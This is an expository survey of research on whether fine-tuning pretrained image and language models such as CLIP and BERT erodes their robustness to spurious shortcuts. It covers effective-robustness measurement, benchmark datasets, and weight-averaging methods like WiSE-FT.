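# Whether fine-tuning erodes the shortcut robustness gained during pretraining

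## What shortcut robustness is and how its loss is measured

A machine-learning model is robust to shortcuts when it still answers correctly after a misleading cue from its training data stops working. Models pretrained on very large and varied collections of images or text often have a good deal of this robustness. Developers then usually fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on a narrower task. Since 2021, a series of experiments has found that fine-tuning can reduce this robustness. Other experiments find little or no loss. The results disagree partly because researchers have used "robustness" to mean several different quantities, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

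### Grass for cows, word overlap for meaning

A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. In the standard example, most photographs of cows have grass in them, so a model that has in effect learned to detect grass will label most cows correctly. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) showed recognition systems detecting and naming cows correctly on alpine pasture but missing or misnaming them on a beach. The cow's shape is a core feature, a cue that still predicts the label when the background changes.

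Ordinary testing does not catch this, because test images from the same source also show cows on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. The network could classify the training images by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position, since the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It did well on new images with the same layout but no better than random guessing on images that broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned to use position. Researchers call test data in-distribution (ID) if it is drawn like the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is drawn differently. For a fine-tuned model, ID and OOD are defined relative to the fine-tuning data.

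Text datasets also contain shortcuts like the grass. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails, or implies, the second. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by noticing that the same words appear in both sentences, but it would then wrongly accept that "The actor was paid by the judge" also entails "The actor paid the judge". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that MNLI, a standard training set for the task, has 2,158 examples that support this overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the first sentence and none in the second, so a model could handle them with another crude rule about the word "not".

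### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a network learns from broad data without being trained for a particular task. The network turns each input into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer, the head, turns the features into an answer. Much of the work on images uses CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images to match each image with its caption.

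CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", meaning without any training on the task. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the model picks the class whose caption features are most similar to the image's features, so the captions in effect supply the head. Someone with labelled examples can improve performance on that task in two common ways. Linear probing trains a head on those examples and leaves the pretrained features frozen. Full fine-tuning, which many papers call end-to-end, changes all the weights.

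Fine-tuning could introduce a shortcut. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes this to the training updates, which cannot separate the part of the signal that made the task learnable from whatever merely accompanied it. If all the cows in the fine-tuning data stand on grass, the data give no reason to rely on the cow rather than the grass. Earlier work had found that BERT, a pretrained language model, does well on grammatical tests that require it to tell a sentence's subject from its object. But McCoy and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on MNLI, it scored 0 percent on sentence pairs that differed only in that the subject and object had changed places. Pretraining had apparently supplied the information, but the fine-tuned classifier did not use it.

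### The test sets

A fairly small group of test sets recurs in this literature, including in the newest work. For instance, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports results on four of the ImageNet variants below.

- ImageNet: photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual target for fine-tuning, so its own test images give the ID accuracy.
- ImageNetV2: 10,000 new images, gathered by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure.
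- ImageNet-R: renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet Sketch: sketches in place of photographs.
- ObjectNet: objects in many different scenes, with 113 classes in common with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs from 200 classes, all of which a ResNet-50 (a common image network) got wrong.
- Waterbirds: birds cut out and pasted onto water or land, with "waterbird" and "landbird" as the labels.
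- HANS: sentence pairs for natural language inference, half of which break the word-overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it.
- PAWS: sentence pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, for the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset built so that the background is a shortcut for identifying the kind of bird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95 percent of the waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95 percent of the landbirds on land, while in the test data each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. The combinations of bird and background make four groups. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group it handles worst, which is typically one of the two where the background doesn't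 match the bird.

The two text sets work on the same principle. McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, on HANS. On examples where the overlap rules gave the wrong answer, the models mostly scored below 10 percent, when guessing would have scored 50. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) uses pairs like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". BERT fine-tuned on an existing set of question pairs from Quora was over 90 percent accurate on that set but only 33 percent accurate on the PAWS pairs. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised accuracy on PAWS to 85 percent. So the model could learn to attend to word order, but little in the original fine-tuning data required it.

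### Effective robustness

Comparing two models' OOD accuracy alone doesn't show which is more robust, because models with higher ID accuracy nearly always have higher OOD accuracy too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) documented this pattern across many models and kinds of shift. One model may do better than another on ImageNetV2 just because it is more accurate on ImageNet.

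Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, gave an example with invented numbers. One model scores 80 percent on the standard test and 75 on the shifted one; another scores 90 and 76. The second model wins on shifted data by a point, yet it lost 14 points in the move and the first lost only 5. To take the standard accuracy out of the comparison, they plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet models, fitted a line through them, and asked how far above the line a given model sits. This distance is its effective robustness:

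ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

Here β is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy, so an ordinary model has ρ near zero. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) cites earlier experiments in which reducing the amount of training data by random subsampling changed a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

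The line fits best after a change of scale. The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 95 to 96 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 51. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, who followed effective robustness through the course of fine-tuning, obtained this line for ImageNet and ImageNetV2:

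logit(β(x)) = 0.9225 × logit(x) − 0.4896

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) lists accuracies for a large CLIP model that can go into the formula. Zero-shot, the model scores 76.2 percent on ImageNet and 70.1 percent on ImageNetV2. The logit of 0.762 is about 1.16. Multiplying by the slope and subtracting the constant gives 0.58, which converts back to 64.2 percent, the score expected on ImageNetV2 from an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. CLIP scores about 5.9 points higher, and this difference is its effective robustness. The table repeats the calculation for the same model after linear probing and after full fine-tuning on ImageNet. All figures are percentages, except for effective robustness, which is in percentage points.

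| CLIP model | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNetV2 (OOD) | Line's prediction for V2 | Effective robustness on V2 | Average over the five OOD variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 64.2 | +5.9 | 73.3 |
| Linear probe | 85.4 | 75.9 | 75.8 | +0.1 | 71.8 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 76.9 | −0.1 | 68.6 |

The predictions and the effective robustness are approximate because the line comes from one paper and the accuracies from another. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone can move an accuracy by up to about a point, so neither +0.1 nor −0.1 can be distinguished from zero.

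Full fine-tuning raised this model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 6.7 points but eliminated its effective robustness there. The model now does about as well on ImageNetV2 as any model with the same ImageNet accuracy would, whereas before fine-tuning it did much better than expected from its ImageNet accuracy. Average accuracy across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A fell by 4.7 points (last column), with the largest drop on ImageNet-A, from 77.2 to 65.4.

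### Eroded compared with what

The most natural baseline is the zero-shot model, which is the same model before fine-tuning. Taori and colleagues call the difference in OOD accuracy between a changed model and its starting point relative robustness, and this difference is what matters to someone deciding whether to fine-tune. This comparison works badly when the zero-shot model can barely do the task. Wortsman and colleagues' zero-shot model scored below 30 percent on two collections of satellite and wildlife images. When the starting score is that low, fine-tuning can raise every score and still teach the model a shortcut. BERT often has no zero-shot score, because it has no head for entailment until someone trains one.

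A linear probe is trained on the same task data as the fully fine-tuned model but keeps the pretrained features, so the gap between the two isolates the effect of changing the features. By this measure, the CLIP model gained 0.9 points on ImageNetV2 and lost 3.2 points on the five-set average. The table also shows that the linear probe has no effective robustness left on ImageNetV2, even though its features are exactly those of the pretrained model. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which sorts images by how strongly they display known spurious cues, reports a similar drop after training a linear head on frozen CLIP features. A fall in effective robustness therefore does not prove that fine-tuning damaged the features.

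Effective robustness compares a model with an ordinary model of equal ID accuracy, so the result depends on which models count as ordinary. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) fits its baseline to fully fine-tuned models, which as a group therefore score about zero by construction. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fits one line to the average over several ImageNet shifts, so its values are not comparable with the ones above. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) identifies a more basic problem with the usual method, its reliance on a single ID test set even when the models learned from different data. Using ImageNet as that test set may overstate CLIP's robustness, because the ordinary models were trained on ImageNet and zero-shot CLIP was not.

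Models' ID and OOD accuracies also don't always fall on a straight line that can serve as a baseline. On ImageNet-A, whose images were selected using ResNet-50, Taori and colleagues found a bend at ResNet-50's accuracy. Weaker models score close to chance, while among stronger models OOD accuracy rises steeply with ID accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better ID accuracy have worse OOD accuracy.

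### Lower scores without heavier shortcuts

None of these comparisons measures whether a model relies on grass. Lower OOD accuracy, lower effective robustness and heavier reliance on a known shortcut are separate findings, but evidence for one is often cited as evidence for another.

A drop in accuracy on a new test set can come from harder images rather than reliance on a shortcut. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2 to match ImageNet as closely as they could, without trying to remove or reverse any cue, yet models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy. The original accuracies returned almost exactly on a version made from only the easiest candidate images, and the team concluded that the new images were just slightly harder. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022)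 also traces much of the drop on out-of-distribution (OOD) sets to a larger share of confusing images, but it includes spurious correlations in its account of what makes an image confusing, so the two causes are hard to separate completely. *OoD-Bench* (2021) distinguishes diversity shift, where new kinds of input appear, from correlation shift, where familiar inputs appear but the link between cue and label has changed. Only correlation shift directly tests reliance on a shortcut, and the paper measured a noticeable amount of it between ImageNet and one of its variants.

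A model can do worse on a test set built to expose a shortcut for reasons other than the shortcut. CounterAnimal, as described in *SwordBench* (2026), contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal, some against common backgrounds and some against uncommon ones. CLIP does markedly worse on the uncommon ones, which CounterAnimal's creators took as a sign that it relies partly on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tested this by hiding regions of each image to see which ones the model's answer depended on. The CLIP model it tested misclassified 32.1 percent of the photographs with common backgrounds and 46.6 percent of those with uncommon ones, but the proportion of errors that could be attributed to the background was nearly the same, at 6.23 and 7.26 percent. In most errors, the model mistook one animal for a similar one, such as a jaguar for a cheetah.

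That result probably understates the background's effect, because if the background decides a close call between jaguar and cheetah, the mistake would still count as an error about the animal. Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of setting. CLIP's accuracy on these images fell by nearly 24 points on average, with almost no loss for some classes and a loss of more than 50 points for others. CLIP therefore does use backgrounds, but the gap on CounterAnimal is a poor measure of how much.

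Many general-purpose OOD benchmarks are even less suited to measuring shortcut robustness. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that popular ones contain no harmful change in a spurious cue, which would explain why better ID accuracy so reliably comes with better OOD accuracy on them. A model could rely heavily on a shortcut without losing accuracy on such a benchmark. Average scores can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks and found coherent subsets of images on which better ID accuracy did not bring better OOD accuracy, even though the overall average showed no problem.

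To show that a model relies on a shortcut, an experimenter has to test it on examples where the shortcut and the core feature disagree, and see which one it follows. The HANS and Waterbirds benchmarks include such examples by design. The forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* applies the same test to a language model fine-tuned to tell code from prose on data where all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. The model classified English code and Spanish prose by their language.

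Showing that fine-tuning eroded robustness requires running the same test before and after fine-tuning, because pretrained models also rely on shortcuts. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds and found that it recognised 88.3 percent of waterbirds on water and 70.1 percent on land. If a fine-tuned version showed the same 18-point gap, it would be relying on a shortcut, but fine-tuning would not have increased that reliance.

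## Image models lose effective robustness during fine-tuning (2021)

By 2021, researchers had good reason to think that a model's ID accuracy almost entirely determined its OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues plotted the two accuracies against each other for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. Across 219 ImageNet models, a straight line on a rescaled plot accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy. Changing the architecture or training settings, adding more data of the same kind, or training for longer moved a model along the line but not off it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the team tested networks after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and found them on the line each time.

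Deliberate attempts to raise models above the line mostly failed. Of the 204 ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, 86 used some method meant to improve robustness, but the accurate models clearly above the line were mainly ones trained on much more data than ImageNet. Even these gained little, with 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 classes and 1.5 for several trained on a billion Instagram images. A network trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, was 0.23 points below the line. Given the subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues later found inside standard benchmarks, the line is poor evidence that cues which help on ID data and hurt on OOD data are rare in practice, although many people had drawn that conclusion.

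Miller and colleagues also offered a simple theory of the line, which suggests how a model might leave it. Picture two classes as round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ and σ to γσ, where Δ is a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without any knowledge of Δ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

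Φ⁻¹ is the probit, a rescaling much like the logit. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses, so the right-hand side is close to zero and the models fall on a line with slope α/γ. But pretraining data can contain information about Δ, and a model that has learned from it may lie above the line.

Their experiments with pretrained models only partly fit this pattern. ImageNet models were off the line when the team applied them to CIFAR-10 without further training. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-pretrained models were more accurate on both test sets than models trained from scratch, but were back on the same line.

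### A new head on frozen CLIP features

CLIP was the first model to stand far above the line. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, had expected this because a model not trained on ImageNet cannot learn cues that hold only in ImageNet. They added that it can still use shortcuts common to its pretraining data and the test data. Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75 percent of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. To test whether training on ImageNet would undo this, the team fitted a new linear head to the best model's frozen features, using ImageNet's training images.

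This is the linear probe in the earlier table. It gained 9.2 points on ImageNet, an improvement that had taken the field about three years, but its average over the five OOD variants fell by 1.5 points, as Wortsman and colleagues calculated from these results. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 but fell by 1.9 on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. ImageNetV2 is the variant collected by ImageNet's own procedure, so the new head had mostly learned things that help on images very like ImageNet's.

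The features did not change, so this part of the loss comes entirely from the head. Putting the caption-based head back recovers the lost accuracy. Full fine-tuning, which also changes the features, lowers the average further.

Radford and colleagues also trained heads on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled images per class. Effective robustness shrank as the number of images grew, and with the full training set most of it was gone. With 16 images per class, the trained head did as well on ImageNet as the caption-based head but was less robust to the shifts. This comparison is cleaner than the one with the full training set because the two heads use the same features and have the same ID accuracy, so they differ only in origin.

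Radford and colleagues showed a loss of effective robustness and, on four of the five variants, a loss of accuracy. They raised the possibility that the new head had learned ImageNet's shortcuts and asked whether full fine-tuning would have the same effect, but wrote that they had no confident answer to either question. None of their tests set a known shortcut against a core feature.

Some of the lost effective robustness may also have come from the choice of ID test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned images from the YFCC collection. The YFCC models did better on ImageNetV2 than their ImageNet accuracy predicted, while the ImageNet models did better than their accuracy on held-out YFCC images predicted. A model tends to score low on an ID test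 that differs from its training data, which makes its OOD score look high by comparison. Training a head on ImageNet removes this mismatch, so it should also remove the apparent robustness that came from it. The mismatch cannot explain why accuracy itself fell on the other four variants.

### Robustness at every epoch

Andreassen and colleagues at Google Research measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning. Most of their models were Big Transfer (BiT) networks, a family of image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, or on JFT. They fine-tuned these on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned six older ImageNet-pretrained networks, from AlexNet to Wide-ResNet-50-2, on CIFAR-10. The OOD test for CIFAR-10 was CIFAR-10.1, a new set of images gathered by the original procedure. The team explains in the 2022 journal version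 that they picked the six older networks from more than two dozen candidates because these covered the widest range of effective robustness, so the six are not a sample of typical networks.

In all the pretrained models, effective robustness started near zero, rose to a peak during fine-tuning, and then declined. By the end, it had nearly vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. Networks trained from random weights never showed significant effective robustness.

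Effective robustness fell while accuracy was still rising on both the ID and OOD test sets. Full fine-tuning produced the same pattern in CLIP on ImageNetV2. A developer who cared only about ImageNetV2 accuracy would be right to keep training.

The hump is partly an effect of the formula. By the ImageNetV2 line given earlier, an ideal model that was always as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet would have an effective robustness of 2.5 points at 10 percent accuracy, 12.9 at 60 percent and 7.7 at 90 percent. To correct for this, Andreassen and colleagues divided the BiT models' effective robustness by that of the ideal model. Most of the hump disappeared, but the later decline remained, leaving a mostly downward trend through fine-tuning. The early rise is therefore not good evidence that fine-tuning first adds robustness.

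Other definitions of effective robustness can reverse the trend. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, trained image models from scratch to copy a pretrained model's attention maps, which record which parts of an image the network combines. Ponnock defined effective robustness as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, which rose with longer training (correlation 0.978). When measured as distance from a fitted line, effective robustness instead fell with longer training. The results can differ because the ratio can rise with accuracy alone. As an ordinary model moves up the ImageNetV2 line from 60 to 80 percent ID accuracy, its ratio rises from 0.79 to 0.86 while its distance from the line stays at zero.

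"Fine-tuning" in Andreassen and colleagues' title also includes training only the head while the features stay frozen. They used only this method for the pretrained BiT models. For the six older networks, they tried both head-only and full fine-tuning. Effective robustness rose and fell in much the same way with both, although full fine-tuning reached higher final accuracy. The head-only curves, like the result for CLIP's linear probe, are therefore not evidence of damaged features.

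The team also tested a BiT model zero-shot by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. The model's ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below CLIP's, but it had as much effective robustness. BiT learned from class labels rather than captions, so CLIP's language training is not necessary for this robustness.

### What changes the peak, and where some robustness remains

Larger networks generally reached higher peaks, as did networks pretrained on larger and more varied data. Pretraining on JFT usually gave the highest peak, followed by the 21,000-class version of ImageNet and then ordinary ImageNet. The smallest BiT network was an exception to both patterns, reaching its highest peak after pretraining on ordinary ImageNet, and the team could not explain why.

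They varied quantity alone by using networks pretrained on random fractions of JFT. The peak on CIFAR-10.1 rose with the amount of data up to about 32 million images and then levelled off. But all these networks were trained for the same number of steps, which may have been too few to benefit from the largest datasets. The peak is also weak evidence of how much robustness a model keeps after fine-tuning. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, later reported severe forgetting in models with large pretraining sets.

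In one comparison, an extra stage of narrower training lowered peak effective robustness by about a point. Two sets of BiT networks were first trained on the 21,000-class data. One set then trained on ordinary ImageNet before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, while the other went straight to CIFAR-10.

Effective robustness also depended on the fine-tuning data. Andreassen and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10's training images by a published difficulty score and trained on only the 5,000 easiest, the 5,000 hardest or 5,000 at random. The hardest images gave the highest effective robustness but a lower final ID accuracy than the random ones. They suggest that the robustness gain may arise because CIFAR-10.1 contains harder images than CIFAR-10, in which case the hard training images merely resemble the test images. They also suggest that hard images may be more varied.

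Fine-tuning did not remove effective robustness on every distribution shift. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the largest JFT-pretrained BiT network had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but still had some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The team had no explanation for the difference. Miller and colleagues found a similar exception on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, where fine-tuned ImageNet models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. They guessed that a network learns something from ImageNet's varied viewpoints that it cannot learn from the camera images, and that this might help with cameras it has never seen. On satellite images, which are all taken from above, the fine-tuned models stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch.

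Results on absolute accuracy can look different. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracked OOD accuracy during fine-tuning on DomainNet, which contains photographs, clip art, quick drawings and other kinds of picture. Among seven methods, full fine-tuning had the highest average peak OOD accuracy, at 73 percent, and linear probing had the lowest, at 61 percent. These figures use the best point in each run and are not compared with a fitted line, so effective robustness may still have fallen. But they show that freezing the features is not always safer.

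### Images that every ordinary model got wrong

Andreassen and colleagues used ImageNet's own test images to check whether models above the line correctly classify images that other models miss. Every ordinary model in their collection misclassified the same 4.8 percent of these images. A JFT-pretrained BiT network, stopped at its peak, got 10 percent of that group right, or 237 images, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8 percent. The 237 images came from 198 classes, with at most three from any one class, and the team looked through all of them without finding a pattern.

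They also calculated how often the less accurate of two models is right where the more accurate one is wrong. This is rare among ordinary models. The better model gets nearly everything the worse one gets, plus some harder images, as if the same images were hard for all of them. An earlier theoretical result had shown that this similarity, together with a limit on the size of the shift, is enough to put models on a line. BiT at its peak and zero-shot CLIP did not fit this pattern, since they made errors that weaker models avoided and correctly classified images that stronger models missed.

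By the end of training on ImageNet, BiT's answers had become similar to those of ordinary models. CLIP with a trained head, however, still gave unusual answers even though its effective robustness had fallen to about zero. Pretraining was evidently still affecting which images CLIP got right, but it no longer produced extra accuracy on ImageNetV2.

### Remembering ImageNet did not preserve robustness

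Andreassen and colleagues then tried to preserve effective robustness as accuracy rose, but none of their methods worked. Changing the learning rate or the loss function made little difference. Since hard examples had raised peak robustness, they gradually removed the easy ones until 10,000, 5,000 or 1,000 images were left, but this gave no benefit by the end of training. Switching an already accurate model to hard examples did raise its effective robustness, but its ID accuracy fell.

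Their most informative attempt was based on the idea that the model loses robustness because it forgets. Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A standard remedy is a replay buffer, which mixes examples of the old task into the new training. The team fine-tuned ResNet-18, a small network pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10. Without replay, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69 to 39 percent by the time it reached 92 percent on CIFAR-10. With ImageNet images mixed in, it finished with 63 percent on ImageNet. But its effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 still disappeared, whether it saw 1, 10 or 100 batches of ImageNet images per CIFAR-10 batch.

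Replay may have failed because the network had two heads. It kept the ImageNet head and the shared features working, but the CIFAR-10 head learned only from CIFAR-10 images and could rely on any features that predicted their labels. The team partly addressed this possibility with a BiT network by treating each CIFAR-10 class as a group of ImageNet classes, so that one pretrained head could serve both tasks. Training that head on both datasets, with up to 100 times as many ImageNet images, did not help either. A penalty for moving the head's weights away from their pretrained values also failed, because a weak penalty preserved no robustness and a strong one kept the model from learning CIFAR-10 well.

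With replay, ResNet-18 could still recognise most of what it had recognised before, but this did not improve its CIFAR-10 answers on new images. A network can therefore retain its old task and still lose the robustness that came with it. The replay evidence is narrow, covering two networks and one shifted test set, but it rules out the simplest explanation, that robustness fades only because the model forgets what it learned in pretraining.

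## Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights (from 2021)

Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve robustness by changing how a model trains, and none of their changes worked. Later in 2021, Wortsman and colleagues left the training as it was and altered the model afterwards. They fine-tuned CLIP in the usual way and then averaged its new weights with its old ones. Their method is called WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning, and it sets every weight of the final model by one formula:

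weights = (1 − α) × pretrained weights + α × fine-tuned weights

The mixing coefficient α runs from 0, which gives the pretrained model, to 1, which gives the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 for anyone who knows nothing about the data the model will be used on. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either of the two models. Its weights equal pretrained weights + α × (fine-tuned weights − pretrained weights), so averaging keeps a fraction α of the change that fine-tuning made.

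Averaging requires a pretrained counterpart for every fine-tuned weight, including those in the head. CLIP has a caption-based head, from which Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning. BERT has no pretrained entailment head to average with the trained one. The pretrained model should also do the task reasonably well, because it contributes half of the average.

If fine-tuning changes only the head, averaging the weights gives exactly the same result as averaging the two models' outputs, since the output is a linear function of the head. Full fine-tuning changes every layer, so the two kinds of averaging give different results.

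### Gains on ImageNet and under shift

The table gives results in percent for the same large CLIP model as before, ViT-L/14@336px. The zero-shot scores differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from Wortsman and colleagues' own run of the model.

| CLIP model | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNetV2 (OOD) | Average over the five OOD variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 73.4 |
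| Trained head | 85.2 | 75.8 | 72.6 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 68.6 |
| Trained head, averaged at α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| Fully fine-tuned, averaged at α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 76.9 |

Compared with full fine-tuning, averaging the fine-tuned and pretrained weights raised OOD accuracy by 8.3 points, to 3.5 points above the zero-shot model, and raised ImageNet accuracy slightly. On ImageNet-A, where fine-tuning had reduced accuracy the most, the averaged model scored 79.9 percent, 2.2 points above the zero-shot model.

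On ImageNetV2, the averaged model was more accurate than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, but it recovered only about a third of the zero-shot model's effective robustness. By the line given earlier for this test set, an ordinary model with the averaged model's ImageNet accuracy would score about 77.7 percent. The averaged model scored 1.8 points above the line, compared with 5.8 for the zero-shot model and roughly zero for the fine-tuned one.

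Wortsman and colleagues also tested six more distribution shifts, including shifts in satellite images, wildlife photographs and video frames. With α at 0.5, accuracy under shift was 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, and in-distribution accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 points. The method also worked on BASIC and ALIGN, two other models pretrained on captioned images, and on a network pretrained on JFT's class labels.

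Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Protection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, measured several values of α on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16.

| α | ImageNet (ID) | Average over the five OOD variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 58.3 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.6 | 82.4 | 61.9 |
| 0.8 | 82.5 | 58.9 |
| 1 (fully fine-tuned) | 81.5 | 53.8 |

ID accuracy peaks at a higher α than OOD accuracy, but the peaks are broad, so 0.5 is a reasonable default. Tan and colleagues instead penalised the model during training for giving different outputs from the pretrained one. They got 82.5 percent on ImageNet and 62.2 percent under shift, about the same as averaging at α = 0.6. The practical advantage of averaging is that a developer can try any α after training.

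Averaging can also restore ability on classes that the fine-tuning data left out. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a CLIP-type model on 200 kinds of bird. In one run, averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights equally raised the score on a second, held-out bird benchmark from 71.6 to 82.3, and the score on the training task rose slightly, from 91.1 to 91.5. The paper takes this as a sign that specialization isn't necessarily irreversible. But the pretrained model supplies half of the average, so the result shows that the old and new abilities can coexist in one network, not that the fine-tuned model still had the old one.

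### Similar ImageNet scores, very different robustness

Wortsman and colleagues also found that robustness loss depends heavily on training details. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for 10 epochs at two learning rates, which set the size of each update step. The runs at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift. A developer comparing only their ImageNet accuracy would have seen almost no difference. Over a wider range, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ gained 5 points on ImageNet and lost 8 under shift.

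The same thing shows up in 70 small CLIP models (ViT-B/32), all fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) report that the best model under shift averaged 50.7 percent on the five variants and the worst averaged 36.7 percent, although the two were only 1.6 points apart on ImageNet. Any single figure for how much robustness fine-tuning removes therefore depends partly on the settings used.

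Averaging makes the choice of fine-tuning settings matter less. When Wortsman and colleagues averaged the pretrained weights with those from the high-learning-rate run, varying α gave models as good as or better than those they got by varying the learning rate, the number of epochs or the other settings they tried. The only other method that reached the same frontier was keeping a running average of the weights throughout training.

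### Why the average is a working network

Averaging the weights of two good networks need not produce a good network, because a network's output depends on its weights in a very nonlinear way. If the two networks start from different random weights, their average usually does no better than guessing.

Fine-tuned models are an exception. Earlier work had found that if you fine-tune one pretrained model twice, the error stays low all along the straight line between the two results in weight space. Wortsman and colleagues found the same between pretrained and fine-tuned CLIP. On ImageNet and the five variants, the averaged model was always at least as accurate as the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted the same way. For the large CLIP model at α = 0.5, the two models' accuracies averaged 81.4 percent on ImageNet and 71.0 percent under shift, while the averaged model reached 86.8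 and 76.9 percent.

A shared basin explains why averaging does no harm, but not why the averaged model can outperform both of the models it combines. One earlier conjecture is that the average lies closer to the centre of the basin, but this idea came from models fine-tuned on the same data. Wortsman and colleagues leave open how the shape of the basin relates to accuracy on shifted data. Text classifiers can also end up in separate basins even when they are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

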